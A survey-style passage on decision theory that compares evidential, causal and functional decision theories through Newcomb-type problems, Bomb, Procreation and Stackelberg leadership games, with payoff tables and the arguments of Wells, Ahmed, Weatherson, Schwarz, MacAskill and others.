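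Meacham shows that the principle would strengthen the why-ain'cha-rich argument for EDT. With two transparent boxes, an evidentialist who could bind herself in time would commit to leaving the $1,000. In the baseball game, she would commit to the Yankees before hearing any announcement. The principle would therefore excuse evidentialists for being poor in these games, but not causalists in a Newcomb problem where the predictor made its forecast before they were born, because binding themselves now could not affect the forecast.

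The principle would help causalists in other cases too. Meacham imagines a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo who must decide at every step which way to walk. Each step towards a city makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so if he follows CDT, he keeps turning back. He wanders in the desert for hours, although he could have foreseen this and gone straight to either city. If he could bind himself to one destination, he would avoid the delay.

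Meacham nevertheless recommends rejecting the principle. An agent that can bind itself has extra options, so it faces a different decision problem. We also want to know what agents without those options should do. Meacham makes the same objection to defending CDT in Death in Damascus by assuming the man has a coin Death cannot predict.

Wells similarly separates two versions of Newcomb Coin Toss. In the first, the player writes her decisions for both stages on a card, and a proxy carries them out while she watches from a soundproof cell. Eva does as well as Casey in this version. In the second, the player acts for herself and has strong evidence that she will do whatever seems rational after she sees the light. Wells needs only the second version to argue against EDT.

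Wells also denies that Eva is poorer than Casey because she cannot bind herself, since Casey cannot bind herself either. An evidentialist could reply that only Eva needs that ability. That is true, but she needs it because EDT's advice changes when she sees the light and CDT's does not, so the difference between the theories is still part of the explanation.

A weaker principle, which Wells finds more plausible, excuses a theory only if no theory can avoid the bad result without binding. This principle does not excuse EDT here, because CDT avoids the loss. If Eva could make herself follow CDT during the game, EDT would even recommend that she do so. Wells finds this more worrying than Eve's predicament, because Eva makes only two decisions, forgets nothing and keeps the same values.

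### Are Eva and Casey playing the same game?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed argues that Wells has not presented any single decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causalists but end up poorer. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though evidentialists typically also have better opportunities. He adds a case in which causalists have the same opportunities but end up poorer.

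Ahmed's complaint, as Weatherson explains it, is that Eva and Casey are not in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay the fee. Each knows which theory she will follow at the next stage, EDT for Eva and CDT for Casey, and this changes what she can expect from looking at the light.

| What the player expects to do if she looks | Expected return if she pays the fee | Expected return if she looks |
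|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | −$1,000 | −$2,000 |
| Take the box for free | −$1,000 | $1,000 |

EDT and CDT agree about the fee in both rows. A causalist would pay it if she thought she was about to become an evidentialist, and an evidentialist would not pay it if she was sure she would take the box for free. The theories disagree only after the player has looked. Buyers average $224 more than other people who have seen the same light. They also have better opportunities, since when the light is on, 99% of buyers have a cheque in the box, compared with about 67% of those who take it for free.

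So if we judge each choice by what the player knows when she makes it, evidentialists never choose the option with the lower expected return. Ahmed and Price gave a similar defence of Mary's bets on the Red Sox. But here the defence treats as given Eva's expectation about the next stage, which she has only because she follows EDT. If we want to know which rule is better for a player over the whole game, treating her future obedience to the rule as part of her circumstances leaves out the main disadvantage of following it.

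Weatherson is not convinced by Ahmed's complaint, because the players' expectations differ in Newcomb's problem too. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, the original why-ain'cha-rich argument also fails. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, side with Ahmed on this point, although they reject EDT.

Ahmed's claim that causalists can also lose when opportunities are equal is harder for Wells to dismiss. In Ahmed's earlier case of the coin that Death cannot predict, causalists who refuse the coin have the same opportunity to survive as people who buy it, but they almost always die if Death can predict how they break the tie. If poor results with equal opportunities count against EDT in Newcomb Coin Toss, they should count against CDT here.

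### A game of coins and signals

Weatherson thinks that Wells's argument works, but offers a different game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. It has two players, Chooser and an excellent predictor called Demon. A fair coin lands where only Chooser can see it. Chooser then says "Up" or "Down", and Demon guesses how the coin landed. Demon wants to guess correctly. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows:

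| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, Demon predicts what Chooser would say after heads and what Chooser would say after tails. If the two predicted words differ, Demon can tell from Chooser's word how the coin landed. If they are the same, or if Chooser says a word Demon predicted for neither case, Demon guesses by tossing its own coin.

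After heads, Chooser should say "Up" on any theory, because "Up" pays at least 40 and "Down" pays nothing. Demon can work this out too. The theories differ only on what Chooser should say after tails, where Chooser's expected payoffs depend on what Demon forecast for that case.

| Chooser's word after tails | Demon forecast "Up" | Demon forecast "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

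If Demon forecast "Up" after both heads and tails, it has to guess at random how the coin landed, whichever word it hears. Chooser then gets an average of 40 and 28 for saying "Up", or of 0 and 44 for saying "Down". If Demon forecast "Down" after tails, it takes "Up" as a sign of heads, so Chooser gets 40 for saying "Up". It correctly takes "Down" as a sign of tails, so Chooser gets 44 for saying "Down".

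EDT compares the two cells in which the forecast is right, 34 and 44, and recommends "Down". An evidentialist therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. Gallow's theory, which compares the row totals in choices like this, recommends "Up" because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. His followers say "Up" however the coin lands, so Demon guesses at random. They average

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

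The averages for each side of the coin show where their advantage comes from.

| Coin | Follower of EDT | Follower of Gallow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 40 | 220 |
| Tails | 44 | 34 |
| Average | 42 | 127 |

After tails, the two players act differently, and the evidentialist gets 10 more. After heads, they both say "Up", but the follower of Gallow's theory gets 180 more. Demon cannot tell how the coin landed, so that player gains from what they would have said after tails.

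Ahmed's complaint about Wells's game does not apply to the disputed choice here. Weatherson points out that after tails, an evidentialist and a follower of Gallow's theory can have the same beliefs. Both know that they would have said "Up" after heads and that Demon would have predicted this. They then choose differently, and the evidentialist ends up poorer in the long run.

But this game is not fair by Wells's standard. Demon makes its forecast before Chooser speaks, and after heads that forecast is worse for evidentialists. An evidentialist can complain about this, just as a two-boxer complains about finding an empty box. She can also judge her choice after tails by looking only at games in which the coin landed tails, and by that measure "Down" was right. Weatherson only needs to show that if average wealth counts against CDT in Newcomb's problem, it should also count against EDT here.

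The comparison also depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the disagreement. Suppose we replace the 400 with x. As long as x is above zero, both theories still recommend "Up" after heads, and x doesn't affect the choice after tails. The evidentialist therefore still averages 42, while the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x) / 4. The averages are equal when x is 60.

| Payoff for "Up" after heads if Demon guesses tails | EDT's average | Average for Gallow's theory | Who is richer |
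|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 32 | Evidentialist |
| 60 | 42 | 42 | Neither |
| 400 | 42 | 127 | Follower of Gallow's theory |

If ending up richer meant that an agent had chosen better, a follower of EDT would be right to say "Down" after tails when x is 20 and wrong when x is 400, even though nobody can receive x once the coin has landed tails. Weatherson concludes that such arguments prove too much. They favour EDT over Gallow's theory in Newcomb's problem, but which theory they favour in this game depends on x.

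His explanation is that both theories are "consequentialist" in the economist Peter Hammond's sense, meaning that they evaluate a choice by what can still happen. The average over whole games instead measures which theory an agent would have done best to adopt at the start. That average is irrelevant on both theories, so using it to choose between them will naturally give strange results. Weatherson therefore doesn't treat the 127 as a reason to accept Gallow's theory, which does worse than EDT in Newcomb's problem. He argues only that evidentialists cannot coherently appeal to their riches, and he suspects the same of anyone who defends a consequentialist theory. He leaves open whether supporters of theories that are not consequentialist in this sense can use the argument.

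### Paying to see bad news

Lewis accused EDT of an irrational policy of managing the news and said it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree but don't think one-boxing proves it, because functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing, and not for the sake of good news. They instead offer a case with no outside predictor.

Kidnappers have captured John and tossed a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell with a light that flashes red or green. If the coin landed heads, the light is green 90% of the time, and if it landed tails, it is red 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory after each choice, and John is certain that he will choose the same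 way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

Under both CDT and functional decision theory, John should keep his dollar, because paying cannot change how the coin landed. Under EDT, he should pay. If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light should make him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, his two flashes must be either red and red, or green and red. With two reds, the second adds no information, so torture is still 90% likely. With green and then red, Isaacs and Levinstein treat the two flashes as cancelling out, which leaves torture 50% likely. If he is someone who pays, his confidence that he will be tortured should therefore be between 50% and 90%, so paying is good news.

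This reasoning depends on a disputed view about evidence and memory loss. Some philosophers think that seeing red now gives John no evidence about the coin beyond the fact that he sees red at least once. He would then be about 84% confident of torture whether he paid or not, so EDT would recommend keeping his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, and using a separate coin toss to decide the order. John then never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he should be about 86.7% confident of torture if he pays and 90% confident if he does not. EDT therefore recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

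Suppose that 1,000 people like John always pay when they see red and another 1,000 never do. On average, the results are as follows:

| | Payers | Non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| People tortured | 500 | 500 |
| Red flashes seen by people who are later tortured | 945 | 900 |
| Red flashes seen by people who are later released | 145 | 100 |
| Share of red flashes that precede torture | 86.7% | 90% |
| Average amount paid | $1.09 | $0 |

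The payers suffer as much torture as the non-payers and are $1.09 poorer on average. Paying makes each red flash less alarming only because it produces 90 extra red flashes, half of them for people who will go free.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before they have a migraine and, for an extra charge, also sends false warnings at random. EDT does not recommend paying the charge, since it won't reduce the number of headaches. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid it. John decides whether to pay when he has already seen a red flash. Paying now gives him evidence that he also paid before, and so that this flash may be meaningless.

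John's case also differs from Viewcomb, where an evidentialist pays to keep her later self from making a choice she now dislikes. John's dollar doesn't affect any later decision except whether he has to pay again. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because John's evidence depends on what he actually chooses, and no craving or inclination he notices beforehand can replace that evidence.

Isaacs and Levinstein use the case against Ahmed and Price's version of the why-ain'cha-rich argument. Non-payers foreseeably do better on average than payers, so by the same reasoning EDT commits John to the foreseeably worse option. An evidentialist can answer that John should compare himself only with people who are looking at a red light, counting each sighting separately. By that count, paying is associated with less torture. This comparison fits Ahmed's rule that only returns foreseeable on the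 agent's evidence matter. But while the rule favours people who leave with more money in Newcomb's problem, in John's case it favours people who are tortured as often as everyone else and have also paid.

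## Should the agent evaluate single acts or the policy it is predicted to follow?

Suppose a causalist hears about Newcomb's problem a week before the predictor examines her, and can sign a contract that will force her to one-box. Signing affects the forecast because the predictor will take the contract into account. At 90% reliability, signing has a causal value of $900,000, while staying free to take both boxes has a causal value of $101,000. CDT therefore recommends signing for any fee up to $799,000. Schwarz is a two-boxer, but in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* he calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

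The dispute is about agents that made no commitment, usually because they learned of the predictor only after the forecast. Some theorists think such an agent should still follow the policy it would have chosen in advance, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation it might face. Others evaluate the single act and recommend two-boxing, because the agent can no longer influence the forecast. Schwarz adds that even when an agent binds itself in time and then one-boxes, this does not show that one-boxing is a rational choice, because binding turns the later self into an automaton that one-boxes without deciding to.

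### Acting as one would have committed oneself to act

David Gauthier proposed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. He also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it later. Greene restates this in terms of plans in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018): an agent should perform the acts a plan requires if following that plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time.

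Which plan is best depends on when the agent evaluates it. In Newcomb's problem, a plan to one-box is best before the forecast, but a plan to two-box is best after it. The same is true when both boxes are transparent and one-boxing means leaving the $1,000 after seeing the million. Gauthier's proposal does not specify when to evaluate the plan. In the smoking lesion problem, the timing makes no difference because planning to abstain would not remove the lesion, so Susan should plan to smoke and then do so.

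By 1993, Gauthier had retreated to a weaker view, on which an agent should follow a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the plan. One-boxers pass this test, because without the plan they would probably have had only $1,000. But if someone plans to carry out a threat that would also harm them, and the threat fails to deter, carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never made the plan, so the weaker view no longer supports doing so.

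Under Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, agents evaluate a plan as of the time they actually resolved to follow it. Greene objects that an agent who first hears of the predictor after the forecast will have made no such resolution, and so should two-box under McClennen's theory.

Meacham avoids this difficulty by using hypothetical commitments. His cohesive decision theory recommends the acts that an agent would have bound itself to perform if it could have done so at the very start. It ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every possible decision problem, by this formula:

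C(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · u(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, and u(w) is the value of w. The term ic(w : S) is the probability of w under strategy S according to the agent's *initial* beliefs, which one can take to be the beliefs it should have before getting any evidence. On an evidential reading, this is the probability of w given that the agent follows S. On a causal reading, it is the probability that w would come about if the agent followed S.

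Meacham uses an agent's initial beliefs only to rank strategies. A strategy can still take new evidence into account, because it may assign different acts to agents who have learned different things. This is Meacham's answer to the objection that agents should act on what they believe now. Someone who insists that current beliefs must also rank the strategies is assuming the standard theory.

The evidential reading recommends one-boxing, and leaving the $1,000 if the boxes are transparent. But it also recommends that Susan abstain, because following a strategy of abstaining is evidence that she lacks the lesion. The causal reading lets her smoke, but Greene shows that it may not recommend one-boxing. An agent without any evidence does not know whether the forecast has already happened. Let t be its initial probability that the forecast is still to come. At 90% reliability, a one-boxing strategy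 gains $799,000 if the forecast is still to come and loses $1,000 if it is not, so it is better only if

t × 799,000 > (1 − t) × 1,000

or t > 0.00125. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence has any definite probability of being at one time or another. If it does, moving the forecast to an earlier date could lower t enough to change the recommendation, though one-boxers would still end up richer.

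Meacham concedes that his rule has some odd results. For example, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go and not drink. The rule therefore recommends that she go, even if she expects to start drinking once she is there.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Their agent asks "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" rather than which physical act does. They treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act.

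They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both calculators work, both will show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, though neither affects the other. A reliable predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so the model and the agent usually reach the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection "subjunctive dependence". The agent in Newcomb's problem reasons as follows:

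1. If this procedure outputs one-boxing, the predictor's model probably did too, and the box is probably full.
2. If it outputs two-boxing, the model probably did too, and the box is probably empty.
3. One-boxing therefore has the better expected outcome.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), as under EDT, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000 when the predictor is 90% reliable. The theories disagree about the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get fatal cancer, compared with 1% of other people. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and smoking $1,000. Suppose that half the population smokes, and that 90% of smokers but only 10% of abstainers have the lesion. Abstainers then average $892,000 and smokers $109,000, a gap almost as large as the one between one-boxers and two-boxers. But a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so under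 FDT its probability stays at 50% whether the agent smokes or abstains. Smoking is then worth $501,000 and abstaining $500,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by imagining that a causalist can sign two contracts, one that commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the forecast, and one that commits her never to smoke. She would eagerly sign the first but refuse the second, because it would cost her $1,000 without improving her chance of survival. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to decisions. A causalist can agree that the contracts differ but deny that this settles what an agent without a contract should do.

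With transparent boxes, functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, locate the reason in the quantity that each theory maximises:

CDT: E[U | do(act), observations]

EDT: E[U | act, observations]

Functional decision theory: E[U | do(rule)]

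Here E[U | …] is expected utility, and "do" means that an outside intervention sets the act or the rule. A rule fixes what the agent does for every observation it might make. The third formula leaves out what the agent has observed, so the visible million does not affect the evaluation. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a version of CDT which also ignored observations would leave the $1,000 too.

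| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's 1986 proposal | One-box, if one evaluates plans from before the forecast | Leave the $1,000, on the same condition | Smoke |
| Cohesive, evidential reading | One-box | Leave the $1,000 | Abstain |
| Cohesive, causal reading | One-box, if t is high enough | Leave the $1,000, if t is high enough | Smoke |
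| Functional | One-box | Leave the $1,000 | Smoke |

### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene compares decision theorists to scientists testing a drug. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for whatever it does not affect, and records the results. In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter could vary either people's acts after the forecast or their decision theories before it. According to Greene, people who care about causal effects disagree about the problem because they disagree about which to vary, not because they define expected utility differently.

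The experiments are imaginary. We describe what the agent believes, imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out the average results there. We have to assume the beliefs are accurate because in Nozick's original essay the player has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and we can't infer from that confidence what anyone will actually win.

The table shows which choice comes out ahead, using a 90% reliable predictor and the figures for the lesion above.

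| Experiment | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign acts, holding the forecast or lesion fixed | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Taking everything, by $1,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |
| Assign theories before the forecast | One-boxing, by $799,000 | Leaving the $1,000, by $799,100 | Smoking, by $1,000 |
| Assign nothing, and compare people with the same evidence | One-boxing, by $799,000 | Taking everything, by $1,000 | Abstaining, by $783,000 |

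The last row matches EDT unless people's cravings already reveal whether they have the lesion. Greene calls this experiment nonstandard because it measures a correlation instead of a causal effect. Assigning theories gives the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because a person's theory can influence a later forecast but not a lesion.

Greene tests theories because it seems odd to him for rationality to be a handicap. He thinks that among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. He does not accuse people who test acts of inconsistency, but says they should accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem.

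His approach doesn't support one-boxing if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. No theory the agent adopts could then influence the forecast, so the experiment would test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality. Functional decision theory still recommends one-boxing, because subjunctive dependence does not require the agent's choice to come before the forecast.

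In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues against the theory with a case called Procreation. Someone knows that having children would make their life miserable, but they would rather exist miserably than not exist. They also have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, so it recommends having children. If they followed causal decision theory, they would remain childless and have a much better life. Comparing what would happen if they adopted each theory now also favours staying childless, since the theory they adopt can't affect what their father did.

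One reader replied to Schwarz that the story is inconsistent, because the same reasoning would have to explain why every earlier generation had children. Schwarz answered that the father's choice only has to be likely to match his child's. In that version, he sees no meaningful sense in which followers of functional decision theory do better than causalists.

### Does the predictor reward a theory or an act?

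An experiment can't show which decision theory is better if someone rewards people just for holding one of them. Greene therefore requires that rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the agent's theory, a condition he calls theory-extensionality. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, their deaths would not count against CDT, just as we would learn nothing about a flu treatment if somebody poisoned all the patients who received it.

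Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor puts a million in the box if it forecasts one-boxing, whatever the agent's reasons. A causalist who had signed the contract would probably find the million, and so would someone who one-boxed out of superstition. Greene therefore rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. The predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, and causalists happen to consider one-boxing irrational.

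Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make this theory's followers rich and everyone else poor, but that would not make the theory good. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, gives the million to anyone who predictably one-boxes, however they reach that decision.

Schwarz thinks the condition excludes too little. In his Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same, but the predictor filled the opaque one if it found that the agent would two-box in the *original* problem. Everyone should take both boxes. If the predictor is 90% reliable, people who would one-box in the original problem average $101,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, and people who would two-box in the original average $901,000. Someone equally likely to face either game would average $500 more as a two-boxer.

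Newcomb's Revenge meets Greene's condition too, since its predictor responds to an act and not a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness more strictly, requiring that the outcome depend only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, which rules out Newcomb's Revenge. But Schwarz points out that a causalist will say this also rules out the original problem, where the payoff depends on what is already in the box. He concludes that supporters of functional decision theory have no neutral way to define the fair problems in which that theory is supposed to do best.

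A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, while predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare. If so, one-boxers may well do better in ordinary life, but that would depend on what the world happens to be like. Greene can accept this, since he suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

### When does a forecast depend on the agent's procedure?

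Functional decision theory has to distinguish predictors that model an agent's decision procedure from those that rely only on a correlation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor doesn't model anyone's decision procedure, so the theory apparently recommends two-boxing. It would apparently recommend the same with Neal's predictor, which sorts people by facts such as height and place of birth. Abram Demski suggested that defenders could accept this result. MacAskill replies that they would then lose much of their motivation for the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

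He also argues that the distinction produces arbitrary jumps. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in their boxes. This resembles the lesion, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Suppose instead that an observer checks people for the condition and puts money in the boxes of those who have it. This resembles a prediction, so the theory presumably recommends one-boxing. Some observers would fall between these cases because they only partly understand what they are doing, and at some point a tiny difference in understanding would have to reverse the recommendation.

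There may be no fact about which procedure a physical system is running. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means what it usually does, but the same function in different notation if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad. Whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure would similarly depend on how someone chose to interpret the predictor's outputs.

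Schwarz objects on technical grounds that the theory requires agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods. If a function returns one-boxing for a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to return two-boxing for that input. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from supposing that it returns two-boxing, including both that the box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full account of such suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, a supposition that could be true.

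MacDermott and colleagues' formula for functional decision theory also gives a definite answer, but only after someone has specified which forecasts depend on the agent's rule. MacAskill thinks this information is missing. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the theory may be underdefined but argues that well-defined variants can achieve what the theory attempted.

### The Bomb case

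MacAskill's best-known counterexample would remain even if defenders solved these problems. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. It also left a note explaining that it had predicted Right and planted the bomb. The agent has a happy life, is the only person left in the universe, and will never face another predictor.

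Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because if the agent's decision procedure output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb.

Suppose avoiding this death is worth D dollars to the agent. Before the predictor acts, a policy of taking Left even when a bomb is visible has an expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, while a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. The Left policy is better unless D exceeds 10²⁶. Once the agent sees the bomb, however, Left costs D dollars and Right costs $100.

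MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain which state it is in and what outcome each act will have should take the act with the best outcome. Functional decision theory violates the principle here, and also when it recommends leaving behind $1,000 that the agent can see.

Demski defends the recommendation by judging policies from before the agent sees anything, using the probabilities given in the problem. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible. In nearly all of them, an agent disposed to take Left survives and keeps its $100.

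MacAskill objects that the probabilities an agent held before learning more are a poor guide. A person might expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then taste both and prefer hummus. She should obviously choose hummus, even though her original beliefs favour avocado. Demski answers that even by those beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. This answer works for sandwiches because the policy that looks best in advance still has her eat the one she prefers after tasting. In Bomb, the policy that looks best in advance requires an act that looks worse once the agent has read the note, because the agent then knows that it is in the one case where the policy is fatal.

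Another reader of MacAskill's essay asked what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The predictor would then almost never plant a bomb, and an agent that found one should take Right and pay the $100. In this version, policy-based theories agree with CDT and EDT.

If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent might be the simulation. That possibility gives it a reason to take Left only if it cares about the real person, as in the simulated version of Newcomb's problem. An agent that cared only about itself would take Right. The reader thought that humans plausibly have such selfish values and that a policy-based theory cannot accommodate them.

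*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the same recommendations but bases them on something like cooperation with one's past self. That explains why an agent would keep a promise that is now against its interests. It is less persuasive in Bomb, where the past self has already had whatever benefit the disposition brought, and the agent will die if it cooperates now.

### Giving up on what lies ahead

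*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, defends functional decision theory. Weatherson calls Levinstein and Soares non-consequentialists in Hammond's sense because they do not judge a choice only by what can still happen. In Weatherson's game of coins and signals, x is a payoff available only after heads. Yet someone who evaluates whole policies should say "Up" after tails if x is above 60, and "Down" if it is below.

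Weatherson's argument against evidentialists who appeal to their riches therefore does not apply to people who evaluate policies, because x affects what they recommend. They can use the why-ain'cha-rich argument consistently, but they must sometimes ask an agent to accept a guaranteed loss for the sake of outcomes that are no longer possible. Weatherson thinks there are independent arguments against such theories, especially in cases like Bomb, where a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

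MacAskill suggests that causalists can keep most of the appeal of evaluating policies without this drawback. His "global" version of CDT evaluates acts, rules and characters separately, each by its own effects. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a causalist can say that it is right to become a one-boxer before the forecast and still right to two-box after it. On this view, the one-boxer's disposition was rational to acquire even though it leads to an irrational act.

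Gauthier's original proposal rules out that description, because it implies that any act that follows from a rational disposition is rational. Bomb is a hard case for this principle. Before the forecast, being disposed to take Left will almost certainly save the agent $100, but an agent that has read the note will burn to death if it acts on that disposition.

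## When does being predictable pay, and when does it cost?

Employers, rivals and swindlers use forecasts to serve their own interests, unlike the predictor in Bomb, who is long dead, or Newcomb's predictor, who has no stated reason to fill boxes for anyone. Whether an agent gains from being predicted by someone with such interests depends on how the predictor's best response to each act affects the agent.

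### A game that rewards being foreseen

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses a standard two-player game in which being predicted can help a player. The version below adds 1 to each of the agent's payoffs, which doesn't change how either player should choose. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Predictor plays Left | Predictor plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
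| Agent plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The predictor does best by playing Left against Up and Right against Down. The agent gets 1 more from Up than from Down, whichever column the predictor plays. A predictor that knows only the payoffs will therefore expect Up and play Left, so the agent gets 2.

Now suppose the predictor can foresee that this particular agent will play Down. The predictor then plays Right, and the agent gets 3. The agent's gain doesn't reduce the predictor's payoff, which is 1 either way.

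An agent that follows CDT cannot collect this gain. By the time it acts, the predictor has already made its forecast and chosen a column. Let p be the agent's probability that the predictor chose Right:

U(Up) = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

U(Down) = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Up is better by 1 whatever p is, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000. An agent that reasons this way plays Up, but a good predictor foresees this and plays Left, so the agent gets 2 again. An agent following EDT instead compares the 3 that usually follows Down with the 2 that usually follows Up. If the predictor is 90% reliable and always acts on its forecast, Down returns 2.8 on average and Up returns 2.2. Down has the higher average return whenever reliability is above 75%.

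Causalists say that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for predicted irrationality. That description fits less well here, because this predictor acts only in its own interest. But its motives don't change the causal structure. A causalist who gets 2 can still say that Down would have yielded only 1, because the predictor had already chosen Left.

### Commitment without a contract

In a Stackelberg model from economics, one player, the leader, commits to an action, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment before responding. The usual example is a firm that fixes its output before its competitor does. If the agent could commit to Down in this way, the predictor would play Right, and the agent would get the extra 1.

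Conitzer stresses that the commitment must be absolute. If the agent only announces that it will play Down, it still gains 1 by playing Up, so the other player will ignore the announcement and play Left. CDT recommends making a binding commitment because this causes the predictor to play Right. A forecast gives the predictor the same knowledge of what the agent will do, but leaves the agent free to do something else. An agent disposed to play Down, as Gauthier's 1986 proposal would recommend, gets the leader's payoff without a contract.

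As leader, the agent can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy. If it plays Down with probability d, the predictor expects d from Right and 1 − d from Left, so it plays Right whenever d is above one half. The agent then averages 3d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − d, which is 3.49 when d is 51%. At 50%, the predictor is indifferent, and the agent averages 3.5 if the predictor breaks the tie by playing Right. In equilibrium the predictor must break the tie this way, because otherwise the agent could always do better by lowering d closer to 50% and would have no best strategy.

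von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that leading is an advantage in a general sense. The leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They are also at least as high as in correlated equilibria, where a shared random signal guides both players. Part of the reason is simple: a leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium.

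### Foreseeing a strategy and foreseeing an act

The follower in this theory learns the leader's probabilities but not which act the leader will perform. A predictor may also foresee each act. If it does, an agent that plays Up half the time and Down half the time faces Left whenever it plays Up and Right whenever it plays Down. It then averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by always playing Down.

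| What the predictor foresees | Agent's strategy | Agent's average | Predictor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the payoffs | Up | 2 | 1 |
| Each act | Down | 3 | 1 |
| Each act | Half Up, half Down | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the strategy | Half Up, half Down (tie broken towards Right) | 3.5 | 0.5 |

When the predictor sees only the strategy, the agent gains at the predictor's expense, because the predictor plays Right every round and is wrong to do so in half of them. A causalist facing a settled forecast can get neither the 3 nor the 3.5, because if the predictor has chosen Right, the causalist will prefer Up, which yields 4.

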